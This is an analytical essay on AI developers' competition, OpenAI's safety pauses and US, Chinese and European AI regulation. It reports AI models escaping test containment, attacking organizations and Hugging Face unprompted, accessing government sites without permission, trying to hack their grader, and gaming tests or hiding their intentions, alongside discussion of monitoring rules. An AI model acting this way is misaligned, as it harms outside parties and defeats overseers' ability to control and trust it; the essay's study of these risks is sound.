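More monitoring might not have prevented the attack. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, the models escaped at least three times in three weeks, during tests for which OpenAI had deliberately lowered their safeguards. Evaluators lower safeguards to find out what an attacker could get a model to do. Such tests can be worthwhile, but they depend on secure containment because the model is less likely to refuse.

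The emails are direct evidence that executives put a deadline ahead of a safety concern. They are weaker evidence that competition was the cause, because the executives' reported reason was the release date, and companies without competitors also set release dates.

According to AsiaOne, five people familiar with OpenAI said that employees had warned its leaders and board about weak security. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. One objection was that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details of many projects. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories.

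Some of those warnings date from before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. OpenAI already had research rivals then, but the pressure to sell products was much weaker, so today's competition cannot be the only cause. Joshua Saxe, the chief technology officer of the AI security company Abundant Security, gives two explanations: OpenAI grew extremely fast over four years, and it concentrated on beating competitors instead of protecting its infrastructure. Fast growth can outpace a company's security even without competition.

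*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the New York Times report, quotes Saxe and adds that Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar escapes. But OpenAI had the most incidents of worrying behaviour, including more than ten in which its models tried to break into organizations without being instructed to. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the AI Futures Project, blamed both poor security and careless training at OpenAI, but said other companies were not much better. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company takes every safety report seriously and recognizes that it has to improve faster.

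The incidents at other companies are consistent with an industry-wide race, but they would also be likely if capable models were simply hard to contain. In that case, a developer without competitors would have had escapes too, though perhaps later and with more time to prepare.

### Less time for harder tests

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that testing a model before release is becoming harder. Models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so evaluators could miss a dangerous ability. A careful developer would respond by testing each model for longer, but competition gives developers a reason to test for less time.

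OpenAI has responded by automating some of its safety testing. In its April 2025 post *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated evaluations to keep up. Every model the policy covers goes through these tests. Experts still carry out slower "deep dives", but only if OpenAI's internal safety advisory group wants more evidence.

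Automation lets a company check more models and repeat tests cheaply. But if a model behaves well because it has detected the test, repeating that test will not reveal the problem. Experts have a better chance of finding it by designing a new test after they see suspicious results, but this work is the hardest to fit into a short release schedule.

### The August pause

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold. Its reasons were the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the highest danger level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety policy. It wrote that making its research environments more secure had caused "great cost and delays".

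Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes new rules for stopping work. The monitoring system alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the training run or test. An employee can therefore stop an expensive run without proving that it is dangerous, which should make it easier to resist deadline pressure.

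The system relies partly on a model's written reasoning. Research by Anthropic and others has found that this reasoning does not always reflect the model's real aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of the problem and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions.

The pause was costly, but the loss was limited because most of the computing capacity taken from Astra went to other models. GPT-6 Astra was on the market by September 11, less than four weeks after the announcement.

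Anthropic responded that it did not need to slow down, The Next Web reported. This fits Gan's model, in which rivals don't react to a small act of restraint. Anthropic may also have believed that its safeguards were good enough, although it has disclosed escapes of its own.

Commercial pressure is an unlikely explanation for OpenAI's pause, because OpenAI slowed down while a close competitor carried on. The attack and the evidence about Astra explain the decision better. They gave OpenAI public-spirited reasons to pause and also selfish ones, since another attack could have brought lawsuits, regulation and lost customers.

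### A shelved model and a postponed listing

In September, Altman told staff that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Former researchers had issued public warnings, and some employees had resigned. Later that month, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, sometimes by accessing government websites without permission.

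On September 28 OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had to balance that persistence against unauthorized behaviour, and that this version "didn't quite meet the bar".

A compute shortage is one alternative explanation for these decisions. Siddiqui reports that heavy use of Astra had forced OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Pausing training can free chips for paying customers, so the shortage probably reduced what OpenAI gave up by pausing in September. It is a weaker explanation for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI had already paid to develop the model and could have charged more for it or limited access if it lacked the chips to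 serve everyone.

Publicity may also have been a motive, since OpenAI announced the delay the day before AI executives met President Trump at the White House. But The Wall Street Journal broke the news, so OpenAI may not have chosen the moment.

Customers also had a reason to want the delay. An assistant that ignores its instructions is a bad product as well as a danger to outsiders, and a business that buys one may have to pay for the damage. Competition can encourage caution in such cases, as it does in Tsoy's model of companies that sell chatbots. It does less to encourage precautions during training, when the people at risk may not be the developer's customers. Holding back GPT-6.1 delayed OpenAI by weeks, but the company stayed at the frontier, releasing a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November.

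It is harder to tell whether safety was the reason OpenAI postponed its share listing. Basu reported that Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". That reason is plausible, because public shareholders could add to the pressure for quick releases. But OpenAI was raising money from private investors instead, and they want returns too. The later sell-off in AI shares also gave OpenAI a financial reason to keep waiting.

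### A safety policy with a clause about competitors

After the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks from their models. Stelling and colleagues, of the AI risk organization SaferAI, note that new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies to account. Most of the industry's risk management is still voluntary, according to Bengio and colleagues, so the wording of a company's promises matters a lot.

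The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two danger levels. A "High" model could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A "Critical" model could create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. The safety advisory group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, so the executives responsible for the company's commercial success can overrule its safety reviewers.

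The policy also allows OpenAI to change its safeguards if a rival releases a model at either level without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and can then make the change only if it

- judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully,
- acknowledges the change publicly, and
- keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

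OpenAI includes the last condition expressly to avoid a race to the bottom. That is reasonable when criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from an unprotected model, because strict safeguards on another model will then prevent fewer attacks. But the argument is much stronger for misuse than for loss of control, because a second model that escapes human control adds a danger of its own.

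The conditions also give the least careful developer a lot of influence. Suppose three companies adopt the same clause and a fourth releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards. Each of the three could weaken its protections to just above the fourth company's level if it judged that doing so would add too little to the overall risk to matter. The combined addition could still be large, and each company would be making this judgment when it stood to gain from a faster release.

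Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When its safety advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from dangerous models that other companies have already released. OpenAI does not apply the clause's three conditions to this step. A careless competitor could therefore make a safeguard seem less necessary without OpenAI having to announce lower standards.

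In August 2026, OpenAI instead began to require stronger evidence that its models were behaving as intended throughout training. The clause makes OpenAI's promises depend partly on its competitors, but it is not evidence that competition has made the company weaken them.

The policy's treatment of the Critical level was a more immediate problem. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, concludes that the policy "isn't much of a commitment" and points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI had no Critical models at the time and expected to update the policy before it had any. When Astra appeared to be approaching that level, the company was still saying that it needed an approach beyond the current framework.

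The Next Web called the slowdown over Astra a test of whether the policy would hold under commercial pressure. It held in that the warning contributed to a delay, but it is doubtful that OpenAI waited long enough, since it had to pause training again within weeks of launching the model.

Laws also influence what companies write. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet requirements in California and the European Union. In a competitive market, a legal requirement has an advantage over a voluntary promise because it also applies to rivals that do business in the same place.

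### Safety practice at Chinese developers

Until recently, Chinese developers published little that would reassure American executives who cite China as a reason not to slow down. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 15, 2026, which found that only 3.6%, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. The period begins before such reports were common anywhere. A company can also test a model without publishing the results, though customers and rival developers cannot give it credit for tests they don't know about.

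Chinese developers have done more since then. Thorbecke describes several examples from the autumn:

- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, and became the first major Chinese AI company to include independent assessments of frontier risks.
- DeepSeek commissioned outsiders to study whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control.
- Moonshot reduced the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
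- Zhipu carried out security reviews before releasing the parameters of GLM 5.3 in stages.
- Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed.

Moonshot's decision is the strongest evidence of restraint, because the company gave up abilities that some customers would have wanted. Releasing parameters in stages is also sensible for an open-weight developer, which cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Alibaba's decision is ambiguous, because a company might also keep its best model closed to charge for access.

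These steps could be a response to the Chinese government as much as to competitors. Officials have announced plans for legislation covering AI from development to use, and a policy document from September added loss of control to the risks developers should manage. Chinese developers also want foreign customers, who may ask for safety reports before buying.

Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, thinks the trend weakens the argument that America cannot slow down because of China. It does weaken the claim that Chinese companies ignore safety. But the reports are little evidence of whether Chinese developers would join a slowdown, because a company can publish a good safety report and still release its next model as fast as possible.

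Plans for more powerful AI are harder to examine. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, Zhipu said it had an internal plan for keeping AGI controllable and safe. It preferred not to publish the plan because its models had not reached AGI. OpenAI left its Critical safeguards unfinished until a model was close to needing them. In both cases, outsiders have little time to find mistakes in a plan before the company depends on it.

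### Race to the bottom or race to the top

A race to the bottom depends on developers expecting lower standards from each other. The accounts from OpenAI describe a different pressure, in which managers hurry to match the pace of rivals' releases. A careful competitor could create the same pressure if it were also quick. In the simulated race, players tended to copy a rival's unsafe move. The closest parallel here is OpenAI's policy clause, which describes something the company may do, not something it has done.

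In a *race to the top*, developers compete to be safer because customers, employees or governments reward safety, and rivals adopt the higher standard. Some events fit this pattern. OpenAI tightened its controls in June as its models approached the top danger level for biology, and Anthropic took similar steps. Chinese companies introduced several safety measures within a few weeks of each other. But companies can act alike without copying one another, because their models reach similar abilities at similar times and the same new laws may apply to all of them.

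Competition may also affect which precautions companies choose. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers could not rule out in 2025 that new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards. Those safeguards were real precautions, but they are much easier for a company in a race to accept than precautions that delay a launch. OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model are therefore better evidence of restraint, though all of them came after its models had caused trouble.

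Employees, however, can push companies toward caution. Thorbecke writes that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are reportedly worried that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely. Developers compete for a small number of researchers, so a company that ignores their concerns could lose them to a rival. Competition can therefore improve safety, but only if the researchers have a more careful company to go to.

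Some causes of weak safety would remain even if the race ended. Trout points out that safety research is expensive at the start and that other companies can use the results without paying for them, so each company has a reason to leave the work to others. A serious accident would damage the reputation of the whole industry, but the company that caused it would bear only part of that harm. Young companies with optimistic founders also tend to underestimate danger.

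Overconfidence is a plausible explanation for the ignored warnings at OpenAI. Executives who were sure that the test environments would hold would have seen little reason to delay a release, even without a competitor close behind. Rivalry would still have made them more likely to ignore the warnings, because a delay would have risked losing ground to a competitor.

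## How the race argument shapes regulation and military policy

A law could make every developer in a country take precautions that none wants to take alone. In the United States, the usual objection is that such a law would help China. David Sacks used this argument in January 2025 to defend Trump's decision to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, which had required companies to report on safety. Transformer quotes his complaint that the order "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

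### What the argument assumes

The full argument has four steps:

1. Safety rules slow American developers enough to matter.
2. Chinese developers face no similar delay.
3. The rules therefore let China take the lead.
4. A Chinese lead would do more harm than the rules prevent.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" because its supporters want to win first and deal with safety later. He asks whether dropping safety rules would make a country more secure, not whether there is a race, and concludes that if every country drops them, all become more vulnerable.

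How far a rule sets developers back depends on whether it delays releases or research. If the government tested every new American model for 30 days before release, each model would reach customers a month late, but the delays wouldn't add up, because developers could work on the next model in the meantime. A rule that slows research would set them back further each year. By Greenblatt's formula, a company that monitored all its research the way OpenAI monitors some of it would lose about a month of progress a year. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, that loss would eliminate an American lead of four to seven months in four to seven years.

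Abiri argues that well-designed rules can speed companies up. British financial firms that tested products in a regulator's supervised "sandbox" got authorization 40% faster than usual. The US drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. But these examples compare faster approval systems with slower ones, not with having none, and a 9.9-month review would take longer than the entire American lead. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57% of investors named clear regulation as the main thing that would help their market grow. That survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, so it is weak evidence about AI.

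China's regulations have slowed its own AI developers. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their algorithms, undergo security assessments and respect "core socialist values". Baidu released its chatbot ERNIE Bot about six months late because regulators were assessing it. The process later sped up, and 346 services had registered by March 2025.

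China's government has also weakened its rules to help its companies. The final 2023 rules dropped a licensing requirement that the draft had applied to every service. Abiri sees this as Beijing's own form of the Regulation Sacrifice. The remaining rules apply to public products and focus on content. They can delay a launch but probably do little to slow research or stop a company from training a dangerous model.

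Even if American rules did slow developers down, a lead in AI may not last long anyway. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% to 1.7% between January 2024 and February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024, partly because the best models were already close to the maximum score.

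A rule that delays an American release also delays Chinese developers' chance to copy from it, so a month's delay doesn't necessarily shorten the American lead by a month.

It is harder to test whether a Chinese lead would be worse than weak safety rules. Abiri argues that a country that races without safeguards gets only a short lead, because its rivals soon have similar models. He argues that it also creates lasting dangers, because criminals who want help with cyberattacks or biological weapons soon have such models too. Like Katzke and Futerman, he also worries that hurried developers will lose control of AI, so the comparison depends partly on how likely that is.

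### How a supporter of racing could answer

Even a short lead can be valuable. If AI is about to take over AI research, being four months ahead at that moment could matter more than being several years ahead in an ordinary industry. And if rivals catch up quickly, the leader has less time to spare for safety reviews.

American rules also can't protect Americans from a dangerous model that a Chinese company publishes for anyone to download. A country that regulates alone bears all the disadvantages of its rules and gets only part of the benefit. This is the best reply to Abiri, because he describes a problem that countries create together and that one country's law can't solve.

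The United States has more influence over the race than a single company does. In Gan's model, a developer that slows down alone achieves about 27% of what a rule for all three developers would achieve. An American law would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta, which make up nearly the whole frontier. It would leave out Chinese developers, who are months behind and partly rely on American models. The race argument is therefore convincing against an American law that nearly stops research or adds a ten-month review. It is much weaker against a law that requires companies to publish safety plans, report incidents or allow a few weeks of testing.

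### California and the fight over state laws

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. In 2024, a campaign website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, saying that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give people a false sense of security about smaller models in risky uses. He also had an economic reason for caution, since many of the affected companies are in California. The campaign against the bill succeeded, but the warning about China probably did not decide the outcome.

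Opponents of state regulation then turned to Congress. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Arbel and Tokson quote a lobbyist who said the country was in a race with China and that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race. Despite the argument about China, the Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1, after state officials from both parties objected to losing their powers.

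Companies could fairly complain about following 50 different sets of rules even if China had no AI industry. A single federal standard would solve that problem, but the 2025 ban didn't include one.

After the ban failed, Trump signed an order that set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department. The department then joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The race argument explains this case poorly, because rules against discrimination by AI have little effect on how fast a company can train its next model. Opposition to this kind of regulation, regardless of what China does, explains it better.

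In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a compromise in the House, a draft called the Great American AI Act that combined federal safety rules with a three-year override of state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the override covered laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Such laws, including the ones on frontier models that California and New York had already passed, are the state laws most relevant to catastrophic risk. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought the override would make it do more harm than good.

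### Money for candidates

Technology companies and investors have also put money into elections. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can raise unlimited money but can't give it directly to candidates). According to Transformer, it raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta launched two super PACs, one for AI policy in California and one for state candidates elsewhere.

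The China argument is useful to such groups because it appeals to voters who don't care whether OpenAI or Meta makes more money. But the amount raised doesn't show how many votes the money changed, and the companies would have had reasons to oppose regulation even without a race with China. A month after the November midterms, Congress had stronger AI bills before it than ever. None of them has passed, and they might have had more support without the groups' spending, so the money wasn't necessarily wasted.

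### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". The plan predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. It calls for less regulation, faster construction of AI infrastructure and more government purchases of AI, particularly by the military. It also discourages states from regulating AI.

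Some of these policies could plausibly help the United States compete. A data centre that opens a year earlier, for example, gives American developers more compute. Although the plan takes its title and some of its reasoning from the race, other policies in it have little to do with speed. Arbel and Tokson note that it also calls for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal safety guidance. This wouldn't noticeably speed up any developer, but it fits the administration's wider politics.

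Companies had used the same argument to ask for different things. In its comments on the plan, Google called for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the government and warned that state rules could undermine national security. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that Anthropic wanted fewer barriers to using AI but also asked the government to build the ability to test any powerful AI system quickly. Anthropic's request for testing shows that fear of China can also be a reason for oversight.

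### "Speed wins" at the Pentagon

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has applied the race argument to the armed forces. In an order to build AI into various military systems, he said that military AI will be a race and "therefore speed wins". He added that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI doesn't always do what people intend. The race argument is used here to support using AI sooner and accepting more mistakes, as well as regulating companies less.

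The military had other reasons to want AI, and its interest began well before this order. Its budget request for AI rose under Biden, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Suppliers encouraged this interest. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, for example, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Some companies also became more willing to do military work. Google dropped its 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons and argued that democracies should lead in AI.

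Hegseth's reasoning is stronger for some systems than for others. If an enemy uses AI to find flaws in military networks, slow defenders may lose, and an imperfect tool that finds most of the flaws is better than none. If a program plans deliveries badly, staff can correct the plans. But a drone that picks the wrong target may kill civilians or the army's own soldiers, and a mistake between nuclear powers could start a war. No single ranking of the risks of delay and of imperfect systems is probably right for all of these cases.

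Arbel and Tokson also worry that commanders who think they are in a race will be tempted to let AI act without waiting for their approval, because it makes decisions faster than people. Once both sides do so, a commander who insists on checking each decision is at a disadvantage. The order therefore increases the need for careful testing beforehand, even though it directs people to accept less testing.

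### From a cancelled ceremony to government access

On May 21, 2026, Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony. The draft would have set up a voluntary way for the government to examine AI models before their release. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump told reporters, adding that he didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead (Fortune, 2026). The delay may have had a more ordinary reason, since some sources told Nextgov/FCW that several technology executives couldn't attend (*White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026).

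Twelve days later, Trump signed an order after all. A CNBC reporter quoted in *Trump Just Signed a Scaled-Back AI Executive Order* (Ehsan, 2026) called it slightly weaker than expected. The order gave the Treasury and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release. Mondaq notes that the order doesn't allow this to become a compulsory licence or approval.

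Anthropic's Mythos model contributed a lot to the change. Bullock writes that officials had dismissed AI's national security risks for months, but that their statements and actions changed remarkably after Anthropic announced Mythos and its cyber abilities in April. Banks were also worried. In *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, Cameron (2026) says that Mythos partly inspired the order Trump had postponed. The signed order also created a clearinghouse where government, technology companies and operators of power grids and hospitals can find and fix software flaws.

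The government soon went further than a voluntary order. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, concluded that companies now faced licensing in practice, even though the June order ruled it out.

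This time, export controls kept an American company's best models off the market for 19 days. That is short compared with a lead of several months, but it shows that the administration would give up some speed when it considered a model dangerous enough. This can be consistent with the race argument, because a lead is worth less if rivals or criminals can use the same model.

The administration remained divided over how much control it wanted. A draft order to create a self-regulatory body for frontier developers had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. At the end of September, the White House presented an order on "super intelligence" together with the voluntary safety accord. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to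 Robles (2026), *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

In October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By early December, the force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

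### Three bills in Congress

Congress moved more slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. By December 4, members had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

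| Bill | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

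The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. It would let the government limit both the inputs to AI development and the growth of capabilities, and require companies to keep people in charge of research. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow the government to ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect other people.

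Emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would be 32 times as long by then. Regulators would have to write rules for models far more capable than the ones that prompted the bill.

### A weaker argument, or one with a new purpose?

The race argument has lost influence in Congress as a reason to override state AI laws. Opponents of those laws used it in 2025 to support a ten-year ban on them, and the June 2026 draft still included a three-year override. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. But these bills are only proposals, and in September House Speaker Mike Johnson was still citing China as a reason to let AI companies regulate themselves. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should help the bills, although Trump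 could veto them.

Supporters of regulation have also adopted the argument. When Obernolte introduced an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act in July, he said it would "ensure the United States remains the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That version would have required independent audits, risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. In December, the Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran urged his party to answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let the country move fast. These politicians may believe that safer AI is a competitive advantage, or they may mention China because it makes laws easier to pass.

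The administration has changed how it uses the race argument more than it has retreated from it. In May, Trump cited the US lead over China as a reason not to let the government examine new models. By October, he had put intelligence officials in charge of AI policy. A government that sees AI as part of a contest with China has good reasons to find out what its companies are building and who can access it, but the same view makes officials reluctant to slow development. They have accepted tests, audits and a temporary withdrawal, but not a law that would slow the whole industry, so the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth go well beyond current policy.

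### Europe's version of the argument

The European Union gives more weight to precaution and public authority, but it also worries about falling behind. In April 2025, the European Commission committed itself to making Europe a global leader in AI and asked how it could reduce the burden of its AI Act on smaller companies. Europe competes with the United States as well as China, so European companies can ask for lighter rules without mentioning China. Vance encouraged them in February 2025, when he warned a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry.

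Europe is also the usual example of regulation slowing innovation. Abiri relies on the law professor Anu Bradford, who attributes most of Europe's technology gap to other causes, such as limited investment capital, harsh bankruptcy rules and restrictive immigration. If she is right, lighter AI rules alone would not let Europe catch up. She accepts, however, that compliance costs are a real burden for small companies.

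Some governments are settling on similar rules despite the rivalry. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that frontier developers should follow and publish safety frameworks. Such rules take little time to comply with, which may be why the race argument has been less effective against them than against compulsory testing or licensing.

### What the public wants

Most Americans don't share the view that speed should come first. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. But the question didn't cover what people would give up for a slower pace.

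In a December 2025 survey experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States choose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and was either national or international. Because the researchers combined these features at random, they could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

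People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first. If the two versions appeared equally often, people chose the safety-first version about 56% of the time and the other about 44%. The preference for safety was about four times as large as the preference for government over companies, or for international over national rules. It was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States.

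In China, the preference for safety was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.072). This is weak evidence that the Chinese public would accept more risk, but it does not suggest that the public wants to race. Chinese participants preferred national rules to international ones, while Americans had no clear preference, which could make it harder to win public support for a treaty in the two countries that matter most.

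The experiment didn't mention competition with China, so it can't show whether the race argument changes people's minds. To find out, researchers could tell a random half of participants that safety rules might let China take the lead, and compare their choices with the other half's. If the preference for safety shrank a lot, politicians who invoke China would be appealing to a real concern among voters. If it barely changed, the argument's influence would have to come from others, such as companies, officials or donors.

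Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than everyone else. Many AI policymakers belong to that group, which may help explain why the race argument has had more success in Washington than the polls would suggest.

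## Attempts to slow down together

No American law limits how fast a developer may improve its models, so in 2026 people inside the industry looked for a way to slow down by agreement. They needed an agreement because a developer that slows down alone falls behind and removes little of the danger, since its rivals keep taking risks. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a company that pauses for two months while its rivals carry on ends up with a horizon about a third shorter than theirs (2^(−2/3.6) = 0.68). In Gan's model, one developer's restraint brings only about a quarter of the safety gain from a common rule.

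A developer can therefore sincerely want a slower race and still refuse to slow down first, like the evenly matched firms in Fudenberg and Koh's example.

### What the employees asked for

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down.

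The signatories did not ask for a slowdown. They did not specify a speed limit, a date or a level of danger at which pacing should begin, and they asked nothing of their own employers. Some went further than the statement. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI startup Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

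The modest request probably attracted people who think the current pace is acceptable but want a way to slow down if that changes. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Eight of the first 20 people listed work at Anthropic, and none works at xAI or a Chinese company. Many signatories can see models that outsiders can't, so the statement is good evidence that many people who know the technology well worry about the pace. It is weaker evidence that they would accept a slowdown, because signing required little of them.

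### Amodei's plan

Amodei went further on September 12 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asks companies to improve their models more slowly. One of the two reasons he gives is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled supports this.

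His other reason is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. He describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the grader scoring their work. The attack did little economic damage, but he worries that in 6 to 12 months, by his own estimate, a more capable swarm that is no better behaved could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Other companies, including Anthropic, have had similar but less severe incidents, so he rejects the idea that the attack was one company's failure.

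Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. Today's models can do these things, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. Gan's model makes the same assumption.

Pacing, as Amodei defines it, does not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

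1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. The team checks that the company keeps its safety promises, reports incidents and helps assess both finished models and the training that produces them.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
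3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on its own and called on governments to require them at other frontier companies. The commitment doesn't limit Anthropic's speed, and Gan finds that audits alone do not slow a race. But evaluators could help enforce a later limit, because someone working inside a company could notice a breach months before the public did. Fudenberg and Koh see value in them for this reason.

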